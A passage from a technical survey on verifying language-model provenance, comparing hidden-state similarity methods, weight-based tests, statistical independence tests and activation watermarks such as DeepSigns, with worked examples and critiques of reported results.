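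The low scores all come from Llama-2 models, and the lowest come from Llama-2-7B with TruthfulQA, the combination used for most of REEF's published results. Zhang, Xu and Zheng reproduced the low scores and then changed only the texts. When they used SST2, a set of sentences from film reviews, Mistral-7B's score against Llama-2-7B rose from 0.20 to 0.68. Tang and colleagues also used TruthfulQA, but their unrelated pairs do not include Llama-2-7B.

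Preprocessing is another possible cause. CKA gives most weight to the directions with the most variation, so rescaling the hidden states first, or recording them after a normalisation step instead of before it, can change the score a lot. The REEF paper describes no such step, which leaves the question open. Its implementation does seem to differ somehow from that of Tang and colleagues. Both teams compared Llama-2-7B with its pruned descendant Sheared-LLaMA-1.3B at layer 18, using TruthfulQA. The REEF paper reports 0.968 and Tang and colleagues report 0.573, although their results for fine-tuned derivatives agree to within 0.003. Tang and colleagues used the last token's hidden state, and the REEF team may have used another, which could explain the difference just as easily as preprocessing.

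### Measuring how states change between layers

Tang and colleagues' replacement, TrFP, is based on the idea that two models may reach similar hidden states by different routes. Each transformer layer changes the hidden state it receives, and the change depends on the layer's weights. TrFP measures the sizes of these changes rather than the resulting states.

Let h(l) be the last token's hidden state after l layers, with h(0) as the state before the first layer, and let ‖·‖ be the length of a vector. For each probe and layer, the verifier computes

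```
ρ(l) = ‖h(l+1) − h(l)‖ / ‖h(l)‖
δ(l) = ρ(l) − ρ(l−1)
e(l) = ‖h(l+1) − h(0)‖
```

The first measure, ρ, is the size of the layer's change relative to the state it received. The second, δ, is the difference between this layer's ρ and the previous layer's, and is set to zero for the first layer. The third, e, is the distance the state has moved from its starting point.

Suppose a state with two activations goes from (3, 4) to (6, 8) and then to (9, 4). Each step has a length of 5. The first step starts from a state of length 5, so ρ is 5/5 = 1. The second starts from a state of length 10, so ρ is 5/10 = 0.5 and δ is −0.5. The distance from the initial state, e, is 5 after the first step and 6 after the second, because the steps partly cancel. Reordering or rotating the activations changes none of these values, since they all depend only on lengths.

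The verifier then subtracts each measure's average over the probes at each layer. Otherwise, a pattern common to all texts could make unrelated models look alike, much as the shared average did in the LayerNorm comparison. The verifier also divides each measure by its overall spread to put all three on the same scale. For each probe and layer, it takes the cosine similarity between the two models' sets of three numbers, then averages the results over all probes and layers. If one model has more layers, the verifier matches layers by relative depth.

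On the 56 models, related pairs averaged 0.887 and unrelated pairs 0.248. With a threshold of 0.5, Tang and colleagues classified all 770 pairs correctly. With ρ alone, TrFP missed 2 percent of related pairs, and with e alone it missed 4 percent and wrongly flagged 7 percent of unrelated pairs. δ alone did poorly after pruning, with its average score falling to 0.31. The researchers also tested TrFP on one related model and six unrelated ones using five text collections, and the related model scored clearly higher every time.

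The perfect result on 672 unrelated pairs is less conclusive than it sounds because the pairs come from only 21 combinations of families, and versions of the same model tend to give similar scores. Tang and colleagues also assessed the combinations of measures on these same 56 models, so the final version had an advantage it would not have on new ones. The average of 0.248 for unrelated pairs suggests that convergence affects TrFP too, perhaps because some texts cause larger changes in any language model. Still, no other method based on hidden states performed nearly as well in that test.

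### Groups of neurons

FNF, the method of Liu, Ning and colleagues, borrows independent component analysis from brain imaging, where neuroscientists use it to split a scan into networks of regions that become active together. FNF applies it to a layer's activations, recorded while the model reads ten passages from WikiText-2, and extracts 64 groups of units that tend to be active together.

For each group, the method averages the activations of the group's most prominent units at every token, which gives a curve over the passage. It then computes the rank correlation between every curve from one model and every curve from the other, so that only the pattern of rises and falls matters, and averages each pair's correlations over the ten passages. The final score is the highest of the 4,096 averages.

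In tests by FNF's developers, fine-tuned and pruned derivatives scored between 0.50 and 0.97, while models from different families scored between 0.17 and 0.38. FNF also detected a derivative that CKA missed. Solar 10.7B, an earlier Upstage model, reuses Mistral-7B's weights but has 48 layers instead of 32. Its CKA score with Mistral-7B was 0.32, and its FNF score was 0.57.

The clear gap depends partly on which models count as related. Liu, Ning and colleagues want FNF to recognise models from the same series, such as Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-3B, a pair that scored 0.54. But models in a series don't necessarily share weights, and Tang and colleagues list Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-14B as unrelated. A method that groups all of a developer's models together can't show that one of them is a copy of another.

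Taking the best of 4,096 correlations also raises the scores of unrelated models, because some curves will match by chance. The formulas require both models to split a passage into the same number of tokens, which models with different tokenizers usually don't do.

### Attention and concepts

AttnDiff, from the *ATTNDIFF* paper, compares models using their attention weights, which set how much each token draws on earlier tokens. The verifier prepares 60 pairs of prompts that differ in one word, such as "parallel lines never intersect" and "parallel lines always intersect". Each layer has several attention heads, and each head produces a matrix of these weights for each prompt. The verifier subtracts the original prompt's matrix from the altered prompt's and keeps the three largest singular values of the result, which summarise the strongest patterns of change. These values form a table with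 one row per prompt pair, and CKA compares the two models' tables.

The subtraction raised the score of Llemma-7B, a heavily retrained derivative of Llama-2-7B, from 0.29 to 0.99. The paper's summary reports scores above 0.98 for related models and below 0.22 for unrelated ones.

Other results in the same paper separate derivatives from unrelated models less clearly. At a threshold of 0.25, AttnDiff found all 36 derivatives with a precision of 0.818, so it also flagged eight of the 33 unrelated models. AttnDiff scores FuseLLM-7B at 0.996 against Llama-2-7B and 0.785 against MPT-7B. As with REEF's scores for this model, if all the comparisons used the same probes, Llama-2-7B and MPT-7B must score between 0.73 and 0.84 against each other, even though they are unrelated.

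When Tang and colleagues ran AttnDiff on their 56 models, pairs of unrelated models scored 0.751 on average. Bias may contribute, because random data would score about d/(d + m), where d is the number of values each prompt pair yields and m is the number of prompt pairs. Llama-2-7B, with 32 layers of 32 heads, yields 3,072 values per prompt pair, so random data of that width would score 0.98 with 60 prompt pairs. The AttnDiff paper also found high scores for unrelated models with 15 or fewer prompt pairs, as the formula would predict.

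CREF, which Tang and Wu published with other co-authors in 2026, defines hidden-state directions that represent concepts. It measures how strongly a model's hidden states respond along each direction and uses CKA to compare these responses between models. Tang and colleagues used ten concepts with 200 texts each. Unrelated pairs of models had an average score of 0.692, and CREF judged only 2.1 percent of them to be unrelated. This result deserves some weight because the researchers were reporting the failure of their own earlier method.

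### Refusal vectors

Xu and Sheng (2026), in *A Behavioral Fingerprint for Large Language Models*, chose a single concept, refusal. Developers train most chat models to decline harmful requests, and this training leaves a direction in the hidden states that distinguishes harmful requests from harmless ones. At each layer, the verifier averages the last token's hidden states over a set of harmful prompts, μ_h, and over a set of harmless ones, μ_s. The refusal vector is

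r = (μ_h − μ_s) / ‖μ_h − μ_s‖.

The fingerprint is the average of these vectors over the middle layers, scaled to a length of 1. The score is the cosine similarity between two models' fingerprints.

Xu and Sheng tested 76 derivatives of six base models, and the true base model scored highest every time. Quantized models kept a similarity of at least 0.97, and merged models between 0.67 and 0.79. Versions with deliberately broken safety training fell to about 0.5. A pruned version of Llama-3.1-8B scored only about 0.3 against other derivatives of the same model. Eight independently trained models had similarities close to zero with one another.

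That last result doesn't show that models refuse in distinctive ways. The cosine compares activations position by position, and nothing makes separately trained models put the same feature in the same position. Low scores are therefore expected, since even two random directions in 4,096 dimensions have an average absolute cosine of only about 0.01. Comparing by position is also a weakness, because reordering the hidden units of an exact copy would bring its score close to zero. CKA avoids this problem by comparing texts with one another within each model, but this makes it sensitive to convergence.

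Xu and Sheng also compared methods on 48 of the derivatives. REEF, HuRef (which compares weights) and their own method all identified the right family every time. The test was too easy to show which is best, but it shows that REEF can pick the right family from a short list even when its scores for the wrong ones are high.

### Comparing weights instead

The problem of convergence largely disappears when the verifier compares weights. Two models may learn to arrange texts in similar ways, but if they start from different random weights, they are very unlikely to arrive at the same numbers in the same places. In the test by Tang and colleagues, the two weight-based scores from HuRef gave unrelated pairs averages close to zero:

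| Method | What it compares | Average, related pairs | Average, unrelated pairs | True positive rate | True negative rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PCS (HuRef) | All weights | 0.906 | 0.034 | 91.7% | 100% |
| ICS (HuRef) | Combinations of weights | 0.933 | 0.003 | 93.9% | 100% |
| REEF | Hidden states | 0.889 | 0.728 | 100% | 0% |
| CREF | Responses to concepts | 0.898 | 0.692 | 100% | 2.1% |
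| AttnDiff | Changes in attention | 0.988 | 0.751 | 100% | 28.6% |
| TrFP | Changes between layers | 0.887 | 0.248 | 100% | 100% |

PCS and ICS correctly identified every unrelated pair as unrelated, but PCS missed seven of 84 derivatives and ICS missed six of 98. PCS had fewer to check because it doesn't work on the quantized models. In a separate test on Llama-2-7B, ICS scored the heavily retrained Code Llama-7B only 0.018 and the pruned Sheared-LLaMA-1.3B 0.29, while TrFP scored them 0.999 and 0.885.

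SELF, the method of Zhang, Xu and Zheng, uses weights that may be more stable. In each attention layer, a query matrix W_Q and a key matrix W_K determine which earlier tokens a token draws on. An operator can disguise these matrices without changing what the model computes, by reordering the rows of both and by multiplying W_Q by an invertible matrix and W_K by the transpose of its inverse. These changes don't affect the singular values of W_Q W_Kᵀ or the eigenvalues of W_Qᵀ W_K. SELF takes the 256 largest of each from the first eight layers and adds up the absolute differences between the two models. A low total suggests that one model was derived from the other.

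SELF put Code Llama-7B and Llemma-7B both about 12.7 from Llama-2-7B, and ten unrelated models at least 34 away. Pruning moved a model further, with Sheared-LLaMA-1.3B at 23.3 straight after pruning, just under the cut-off of 24. On LeaFBench, SELF had an AUC of 0.986, ICS 0.987 and REEF 0.878. With thresholds set to flag 1 percent of unrelated pairs, SELF caught 98 percent of derivatives and ICS 89 percent. SELF's accuracy on the benchmark was 99.6 percent, but Zhang, Xu and Zheng had chosen the cut-off of 24 partly because it gave the highest accuracy there. Any cut-off from 22 to 26 kept accuracy above 99 percent, so the choice probably did not matter much.

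Almost all these comparisons come from researchers with a method of their own to promote. Tang and colleagues tested TrFP against its rivals, and Zeng and colleagues, whose co-author Wu also worked on TrFP and CREF, tested a method that came first in their ranking. In the *ATTNDIFF* paper, AttnDiff has the highest AUC, at 0.988 against 0.987 for REEF, but that lead is too small to mean much with 69 models. Zhang, Xu and Zheng copied other methods' fine-tuning and pruning scores from the REEF paper instead of measuring them again.

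Repeat measurements, where they exist, don't always agree. For the same two public models, Code Llama-7B and Llama-2-7B, the ICS score is 0.255 in the REEF paper, 0.018 in Tang and colleagues' test and 0.511 in the AttnDiff paper. PCS scores can also depend heavily on implementation. WizardMath-7B's PCS rose from 0.025 in the REEF paper to 0.9996 when Tang and colleagues matched up corresponding weights first, as expected if the lists of weights had only been misaligned.

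A verifier with full access to both models can use both kinds of evidence. A close match in weights is hard to explain without a shared origin, but a poor match doesn't rule one out, because the suspect may have had a lot of further training. TrFP could help with the models that weight comparisons miss, but none of these teams tested the two together.

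## Turning a similarity score into statistical evidence

Unrelated models can have a CKA score of 0.8, so that score does not mean there is an 80 percent chance of copying. A score above 0.5 is of little use to a court that doesn't know how often unrelated models score as high.

A statistical test can provide the rate of false accusations. It starts from a null hypothesis, an exact statement of what it means for two models to be unrelated. The p-value is the probability of getting a result at least as extreme as the observed one if the null hypothesis is true. A verifier who accuses only when the p-value is 0.01 or less will wrongly accuse about 1 percent of unrelated models.

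The probability that a model is unrelated to the owner's also depends on how common copies are, so a p-value alone doesn't provide it. Suppose an owner screens 10,000 models, of which 100 are copies, using REEF with a threshold that flags 1 percent of unrelated models. At that threshold, REEF caught 63 percent of derivatives in the test by Zhang, Xu and Zheng. The owner would flag 63 copies and 99 unrelated models, so most of the accusations would be false. Requiring far smaller p-values would solve this, but the verifier would then need a null hypothesis precise enough for calculating such small probabilities.

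### Renumbered copies show what chance would produce

*Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) uses the null hypothesis that the two models' weights were set to independent random values before training. This is false for a fine-tuned copy, because its training started from the source model's weights. Two models trained separately satisfy the hypothesis, even if they used the same data.

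Retraining the source many times from new random weights would show what chance produces, but it is prohibitively expensive. Zhu and colleagues avoid retraining by using the numbering of the hidden units. Each transformer layer contains a multilayer perceptron (MLP) with its own set of units. In Llama 3.1-8B, the hidden state has 4,096 activations, while each MLP has 14,336 hidden units. The order of the MLP's hidden units is arbitrary. If we swap units 3 and 7, along with the weights leading into and out of them, the model computes exactly what it did before.

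Random starting weights make every order of the units equally likely, and the usual training methods treat all units alike. If the developer had started with the same units in a different order, training would have produced the same model in that order. The developer was therefore just as likely to end up with any renumbered copy of the model.

A fine-tuned derivative normally keeps the source's hidden units in order, so its unit 7 still resembles the source's unit 7. An independent model is no more likely to match the source's numbering than that of any renumbered copy. The verifier can compute the similarity between the suspect and the source, then repeat the calculation with 99 renumbered copies of the source. If the original numbering gives a higher score than all 99 copies, the p-value is 1/100.

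Ranking a similarity score against scores from renumbered copies makes even a crude measure useful. Earlier researchers had rejected the plain distance between two models' weights because some derivatives were further from their source than unrelated models were. Zhu and colleagues ranked the same distance against the distances for 99 such copies, and related pairs got the lowest possible p-value, 0.01.

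The p-value is exact whatever the suspect model's developer did, so an owner doesn't have to trust that developer's account. But it is exact only if the source model's training treated the units alike. A learning rate that depended on a unit's index, for instance, would invalidate the calculation.

### Matching hidden units

With 99 copies the p-value can't go below 0.01, and each further factor of ten takes ten times as many copies. Zhu and colleagues therefore designed a measure whose distribution under the null hypothesis follows a known formula. For one layer, the verifier:

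1. feeds both models the same token sequences and records the activations of every hidden unit in the MLP;
2. computes the cosine similarity between each source unit's list of activations and each suspect unit's list;
3. pairs the units one to one so that the total similarity is as high as possible;
4. checks whether paired units have similar numbers, using Spearman's rank correlation.

If the source's unit i is paired with the suspect's unit π(i), and there are h units, the correlation is

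r = 1 − 6 Σ(i − π(i))² / (h(h² − 1)).

Suppose a layer has five units, and units 1 to 5 of the source match units 1, 2, 3, 5 and 4 of the suspect. The squared differences add up to 2, so r = 1 − 12/120 = 0.9. Only five of the 120 possible orders give a correlation of 0.9 or more: the perfect match and the four orders that swap one pair of neighbouring units. The p-value is therefore 5/120, or about 0.04.

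A real layer has thousands of units, so even a weak correlation can be very strong evidence. With 14,336 units, a correlation of just 0.05 has a p-value of about one in a billion.

Fisher's method combines the p-values from L layers into one. The verifier computes

X = −2 Σ ln p(l)

and compares X with a chi-squared distribution with 2L degrees of freedom, which is how X would vary if every layer's null hypothesis were true. For example, 32 layers with a p-value of 0.2 each would be unremarkable individually, but their combined p-value is about 0.0015. The method requires the layers' p-values to be independent. They are, because one can renumber the units of each layer without touching the others.

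I'll call this the numbering test. Zhu and colleagues also ran it by matching units on their incoming weights instead of their activations.

### A test that survives renumbering

A thief can defeat the numbering test by shuffling the copy's hidden units. The matching step will still pair the units correctly, but their numbers will no longer agree.

To deal with this, Zhu and colleagues used a feature of the MLPs in Llama and many other recent models. Each hidden unit has two sets of incoming weights, called the gate projection and the up projection. For an input x, unit j computes

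σ(g_j · x) × (u_j · x),

where g_j and u_j are its gate and up weights and σ is a fixed function. The verifier matches the two models' units by their gate activations, g_j · x, then matches them again by their up activations, u_j · x. The score is the rank correlation between the two matchings.

If a thief moves the source's unit 7 to position 900, both matchings will pair unit 7 with unit 900. Moving only the gate weights would multiply the wrong numbers together and change the model's output. Zhu and colleagues conjecture, but haven't proved, that there is generally no way to reorder only one set and keep the output the same.

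This gate-and-up test no longer has exact p-values. Renumbering the units changes both matchings in the same way, so if they agree in the original model, they also agree in every renumbered copy, and the copies provide no baseline. The calculation instead assumes that for independent models the two matchings are like two unrelated random orders. This assumption could be wrong if separate training runs produced units with similar roles. A unit's gate and up activations might then both match it to the same counterpart, and independent models would get p-values that were too low. The only way to check the assumption is to run the test on independent models.

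### Results on known models

Zhu and colleagues compared 21 models with the Llama-7B architecture, which fall into six families. Of the 210 possible pairs, 69 are within a family and 141 are between families. Here are some of the results for Llama-2-7B, including two copies that they disguised by reordering, rotating and rescaling the weights without changing the outputs:

| Model compared with Llama-2-7B | Related? | Numbering test, weights | Numbering test, activations | Gate-and-up test |
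|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-1.5-7B | Yes | below 10⁻³⁰⁷ | below 10⁻³⁰⁷ | below 10⁻³⁰⁷ |
| Llama-2-7B, disguised | Yes | 0.52 | 0.32 | below 10⁻³⁰⁷ |
| Vicuna-1.5-7B, disguised | Yes | 0.69 | 0.86 | below 10⁻³⁰⁷ |
| Original LLaMA-7B | No | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.049 |
| AmberChat | No | 0.46 | 0.28 | 0.94 |
| OpenLLaMA-7B | No | 0.36 | 0.70 | 0.29 |

The lowest values are near the limit of what ordinary computer arithmetic can represent. All 69 related pairs reached that limit on the gate-and-up test and on both versions of the numbering test. One of these pairs is Llama-2-7B and the heavily retrained Code Llama-7B, even though their outputs differed more than those of Llama-2-7B and the original LLaMA-7B, which Meta trained separately.

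The gate-and-up values for the 141 independent pairs were spread roughly evenly between 0 and 1, as true p-values would be. This is good evidence that the test isn't badly wrong at thresholds such as 0.05. But 141 pairs, drawn from just 15 combinations of families, are too few to confirm that an independent pair would score 10⁻¹⁰ or lower only once in ten billion comparisons.

The numbering test also confirmed a suspected link between Llama-2-70B and Miqu-70B, a leaked Mistral AI model, with a p-value below 10⁻³⁰⁷. Two other models with the same architecture, Llama-3.1-70B and Palmyra-Fin-70B, had p-values of 0.57 and 0.54. Like CKA, the test can't show which of two related models came first.

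The gate-and-up test can show which parts of a model someone reused, as well as whether any reuse took place. Zhu and colleagues ran it on two Llama 3.2 models that Meta had disclosed making by pruning Llama 3.1-8B, comparing each of their layers with every layer of the larger model. All 28 layers of Llama 3.2-3B matched a layer of the larger model, in order. At the cut-off of 10⁻⁴, the 896 comparisons should produce about 0.09 matches by chance. The larger model's four unmatched layers, 11, 17, 23 and 29, are evenly spaced. For the smaller Llama 3.2-1B, Zhu and colleagues traced 13 of the 16 layers.

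The hardest innocent case is a pair of models that differ only in their starting weights and the order of their training data. Zhu and colleagues trained two such models with the 7-billion-parameter OLMo architecture and compared them at four points:

| Training tokens | Numbering test, weights | Numbering test, activations | Gate-and-up test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 0.64 | 0.12 | 0.81 |
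| 1 billion | 0.79 | 0.48 | 0.44 |
| 10 billion | 0.71 | 0.28 | 0.34 |
| 18 billion | 0.82 | 0.14 | 0.03 |

They conclude that there were no false positives, although the last gate-and-up value, 0.027, would be one at the common threshold of 0.05. Four values from one pair of models can't establish a trend, but the gate-and-up value fell at every step, as convergence would cause it to. Since 18 billion tokens is less than 1 percent of what Meta used for Llama-2-7B, the experiment is worth repeating with fully trained models.

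### Distilled models count as independent

A developer can also train a new model (the student) on the outputs of another (the teacher), a method called distillation. If the student starts from its own random weights, it satisfies the null hypothesis, and Zhu and colleagues count it as independent of its teacher. The numbering test can't detect this kind of distillation because all renumbered copies of the teacher give the same outputs, so the student can't learn the original numbering from them.

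The gate-and-up test is harder to classify. To simulate a determined thief, Zhu and colleagues replaced the MLPs of Vicuna-1.5-7B one at a time with randomly initialized ones, and trained each to imitate the output of the MLP it replaced. When they compared the new MLPs with the corresponding layers of Llama-2-7B, the test gave values below 10⁻¹⁷⁰ for 31 of the 32. The value was about 10⁻²⁶ for the other, whose training had mostly failed.

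This is an impressive defence against evasion, but each new MLP started from its own random weights, so it was independent by the paper's definition. A tiny gate-and-up value therefore shows that the hidden units correspond, which could happen through close imitation of a layer as well as through inherited weights. A student trained only on its teacher's final text has much less to imitate, so its units are less likely to correspond.

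A high CKA score is also poor evidence of distillation. CKA responds to similar function whatever its cause, so a distilled student might score high, but separately trained models score high too.

Tests of image generators have the same limitation. In *Membership is Ownership*, Jiang, Xiong and colleagues (2026) check whether a suspect model reconstructs a private set of the owner's training images unusually well. They trained a student from scratch on 50,000 images generated by the owner's model. The AUC for recognising the private images was 0.982 for the owner's model and 0.492 for the student, no better than guessing.

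### Shuffling probe texts or training data

Since renumbering doesn't change CKA, a p-value for CKA needs another source of randomness. One option is to shuffle the probe texts. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) randomly changes how the two models' inputs are paired, recomputes the similarity many times, and uses a high percentile of the results as the cut-off. If the verifier keeps only the best score from many pairs of layers, it must do the same for each shuffled comparison. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) warns that uncorrected similarity scores rise with the width and depth of the models.

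Shuffling corrects for those effects, but its null hypothesis is that the two models arrange the texts in unrelated ways, which is false for almost any two good language models. By a rough calculation, debiased CKA scores for 200 shuffled texts would vary by only about 0.01 around zero, so even 0.61, the lowest score that Tang and colleagues found between their seven unrelated base models, would be highly significant. The test can therefore give a valid, very small p-value when neither model was copied from the other.

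*Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) uses the order of the owner's training data to test whether a suspect model is independent of the owner's. Language models tend to remember recent training examples slightly better than earlier ones. The test therefore measures the probability that the suspect model assigns to each of the owner's training texts, and correlates these probabilities with the order in which the owner used the texts. If the owner shuffled the data at random, an independent model's probabilities can correlate with that order only by chance, so the p-value is exact.

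The correlations were tiny, typically between 0.001 and 0.1, but the test used many texts. Among more than 40 fine-tuned versions of the open models Pythia and OLMo, all but six had p-values of roughly 10⁻⁸ or less. The test doesn't need the suspect model's hidden states or weights. However, the owner must disclose at least part of its training data, and the order of that data, to any outside verifier, which many companies would resist.

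This test could in principle flag a distilled student, because its null hypothesis concerns the owner's whole training run and not just the starting weights. But Kuditipudi and colleagues tested fine-tuned and averaged models, so it is unclear how much of the training order would survive distillation.

### Public models as a baseline

The numbering and gate-and-up tests need the activations of every hidden unit, which is far more data than the one hidden state per text that CKA needs. A verifier who can't get those activations or the training order can still compare the suspect model with public models known to be unrelated.

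In *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025) built a statistical test from model outputs. They measured how often the suspect model chose the same next token as a possible parent, and compared this with its agreement with each of a set of control models. The test result is positive only if the suspect's agreement with the parent is significantly higher than its agreement with every control. The Holm-Bonferroni correction for multiple comparisons keeps the overall chance of a sampling error at 5 percent.

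The chance of falsely accusing an unrelated model can exceed that 5 percent. Suppose an unrelated suspect agrees with the alleged parent on 42 percent of prompts and with the closest control on 40 percent, because the alleged parent's training data happens to be more similar to its own. With 1,000 prompts, a simple one-sided test gives a p-value of about 0.18. With 10,000 prompts, the p-value is 0.002, although the models are no more related. Using more prompts makes the measurement more precise, but it doesn't help determine why the suspect is closer to one model than the other.

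The results of Nikolić and colleagues follow this pattern. On a benchmark of 531 models with 57 controls, increasing the number of prompts from 500 to 2,000 raised the share of derivatives found from 56 to 77 percent, but lowered the share of accusations that were correct from 95 to 92 percent. The choice of controls mattered much more. With only four randomly chosen controls and 3,000 prompts, fewer than 10 percent of accusations were correct, partly because a specialised model, such as one for coding, needs similar specialised models as controls. Nikolić and colleagues say they can't derive a bound on errors from a poor control set.

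*Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* instead shuffles the scores among candidate models for each prompt, but its null hypothesis is also that the candidates are equally close to the suspect. Rejecting it shows only that some candidates are closer than others, not that the suspect descends from one of them.

A very small p-value can come from a comparison with only a few models. Jiang and colleagues require p < 10⁻⁶ when they check that the owner's model reconstructs its private images better than public reference models do. They used three references per owner, including one untrained network. With thousands of images, we can be almost certain that the owner's model beats those three, but we can't estimate how one in a million other models would perform.

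Whether a similarity score looks unusual also depends on the choice of reference models. *TokenPrint* (2026) compared 32 models using a token-based fingerprint. After a correction for shared vocabulary, pairs with no documented relationship had an average similarity of 0.17, pairs from the same developer averaged 0.25 to 0.28, and closely related pairs averaged 0.33 to 0.35. Two separately trained models from one developer could therefore look suspiciously similar if the baseline consists of models from unrelated companies.

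Even large benchmarks contain few unrelated models. *SetPrint* (2026) reports detection rates at a false positive rate of 1 percent, using 13 source models and 149 targets from LeaFBench. That makes 1,937 pairs, but many involve versions of the same few base models, so they add little information about how a new, unrelated model would behave. Similarly, the 65 models that Zhang, Xu and Zheng used came from only seven base models.

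A simple calculation shows how many independent families a verifier would need. Suppose that none of n unrelated families exceeds the threshold for a given source, and that they are a random sample of the models that might face an accusation. The true false positive rate could still be as high as 1 − 0.05^(1/n), with 95 percent confidence:

| Unrelated families tested, with no false positives | Highest plausible false positive rate |
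|---|---|
| 6 | 39% |
| 57 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |
| About 3 million | 1 in a million |

A benchmark with seven model families leaves only six to compare with any one source. Even if the 57 controls used by Nikolić and colleagues were all independent, they could not support a false-positive rate below about 5 percent.

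## Signatures planted in hidden activations

An owner who planted a signature before release can calculate its false-match rate without testing millions of unrelated model families. For example, 20 coin tosses match a random 20-bit message about once in a million tries.

Early methods wrote the owner's signature into a model's weights. *DeepSigns* (Rouhani, Chen and Koushanfar, 2018) instead put it in the hidden activations of small image classifiers.

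### How DeepSigns writes and reads a message

The owner picks a layer, one or more classes of image, a random string of N bits for each chosen class, and a table A of random numbers. The table has one row for each of the layer's activations and one column for each bit. The owner keeps all of this secret and trains the model to minimise

loss = L₀ + λ₁L₁ + λ₂L₂

L₀ is the ordinary penalty for misclassifying images. L₁ pulls the activations for each image towards the average for its class and away from the averages for other classes:

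L₁ = ‖μ_y − f(x)‖² − Σ_{i≠y} ‖μ_i − f(x)‖²

Here f(x) is the list of activations for image x, y is the image's class, and μ_i is the average list for class i. L₂ ties the average μ of a chosen class to its message b:

G = sigmoid(μA)

L₂ = −Σ_j [b_j ln G_j + (1 − b_j) ln(1 − G_j)]

The sigmoid function turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. L₂ is small when each entry of G is close to the corresponding bit of the message. Rouhani and colleagues set both λ₁ and λ₂ to 0.01.

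To read the message from a suspect model, the owner feeds it training images from the chosen classes, averages the activations at the chosen layer and multiplies the average by A. Each positive number in the result is read as a 1 and each negative number as a 0. The share of wrong bits is the bit error rate.

Suppose the layer has three activations, the message is 1001, and training has brought the class average to (2, 1, 3). Someone copies the model and fine-tunes it, which moves the average to (2.2, 0.8, 2.5).

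| Bit | Column of A | Total, marked model | Total, fine-tuned copy | Bit read from both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, −1, 0.5) | 2.5 | 2.65 | 1 |
| 2 | (−1, 2, −1) | −3 | −3.1 | 0 |
| 3 | (0.5, 1, −1) | −1 | −0.6 | 0 |
| 4 | (−1, 1, 1) | 2 | 1.1 | 1 |

The totals change but keep their signs, so the copy's bit error rate is 0. An unrelated model with an average of (3, 1, 1) would give 1010, which has two wrong bits out of four.

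In tests by Rouhani and colleagues, planting a message barely affected accuracy, which fell from 98.5 to 98.1 percent on handwritten digits and rose slightly for two classifiers of small photographs. The messages survived 200 epochs (passes through the data) of fine-tuning without an error. They also survived attempts to overwrite them with a second message. Such attempts had scrambled 31 to 53 percent of the bits in an earlier method that planted the message in the model's weights.

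These tests were easier to pass than they look. Two of the three models carried only four bits per chosen class, and an unrelated model has a 1 in 16 chance of matching the four bits for a single class. One of those two models had also lost about 20 points of accuracy by the end of fine-tuning, so a thief would have gained little from it. The researchers checked unrelated models for a separate mark in the classifier's outputs, but they reported no such check for the hidden-layer message.

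### The chance of a false match

Suppose each bit read from an unrelated model has an even chance of matching the owner's, independently of the other bits. The chance that at least N − k of the N bits match is

P = [C(N, 0) + C(N, 1) + … + C(N, k)] / 2ᴺ,

where C(N, j) is the number of ways to choose which j bits are wrong. For messages of 32 and 64 bits this gives:

| Errors allowed | 32-bit message | 64-bit message |
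|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 4.3 billion | 1 in 18 quintillion |
| 5 | 1 in 18,000 | 1 in 2.2 trillion |
| 10 | 1 in 40 | 1 in 100 million |

A verifier has to allow some errors, because fine-tuning and pruning may flip a few bits. Longer messages can tolerate many more errors, but they are harder to embed. DeepSigns could embed only 64 bits in its smallest model and 128 in the other two before errors appeared.

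An unrelated model's bits may well be correlated, since they all come from the same few averages, but this doesn't undermine the independence assumption if the owner drew the message at random. Each bit of a random message has an even chance of matching the corresponding bit of any string fixed without reference to the message, however regular that string is.

The calculation fails if the message isn't random, such as a company's name, or if the owner can adjust the secret after seeing the suspect. With 32 bits and five errors allowed, an owner who tried 18,000 different tables A on an innocent model could expect one to "match". The verifier therefore needs proof that the owner fixed the message, the table and the images beforehand. If the owner doesn't want to reveal them, *ZKROWNN* (2023) describes how to run DeepSigns' extraction inside a zero-knowledge proof.

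### Signs, secret keys and scattered layers

Later researchers changed where the message goes and how a verifier reads it. Lim, Chan and colleagues (2020), in *Protect, Show, Attend and Tell*, worked on a model that writes captions for images with a recurrent neural network, an older design that updates one hidden state after each word. They dispensed with the secret table and used the signs of the activations themselves as the message. Their loss adds

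Σ_i max(γ − h_i g_i, 0),

where h_i is an activation, g_i is the sign it should have (+1 or −1) and γ is a small margin. The penalty disappears once every activation has the right sign and is at least γ away from zero.

Almost all the signs were correct at first, but only 70 to 73 percent were still correct after fine-tuning on a different set of captioned photographs. With 512 activations and a random message, 70 percent would be about nine standard deviations above the 50 percent expected by chance. The protection, which also included a secret key in the hidden state, lowered the main measure of caption quality by 3 to 4 percent.

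In *OVLA* (Fu and Li, 2023), the owner trains an image classifier to give a planted response to marked images only after someone adds secret changes to its weights. On a standard set of small photographs, the model gave the planted response about 10 percent of the time without the changes, which is chance level for ten classes, and at least 99.99 percent of the time with them. The released model doesn't include the changes, so an attacker who searches it for suspicious responses should find nothing. It was about as accurate as an unmarked model.

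The verifier needs access to the weights to unlock the model, then reads OVLA's mark from its outputs. A trusted authority must issue the secret weight changes that unlock it. Otherwise, an accuser could work out changes that make someone else's model give the planted response.

In *"Lazy" Layers to Make Fine-Tuned Diffusion Models More Traceable*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) first measured what fine-tuning changes in diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise in many steps. Most of the change occurred in a few layers. When they copied only the 50 most-changed layers, about 23 percent of the total, from a model fine-tuned on dogs into the original cat model, the original model produced dog images nearly as well as the fine-tuned one.

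The owner can't know which layers a future user's data will change most, so the method spreads the mark over many randomly chosen pairs of layers. The verifier sets the signs of selected activations at the first layer of a pair and checks for a planted pattern of signs at the second, then averages the results over the steps of image generation. After 6,000 steps of fine-tuning on similar data, the method distinguished the marked model from an unmarked one 91 percent of the time. Three methods that rely on the finished images were right 51 to 72 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

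### ActiveMark and unusually large activations

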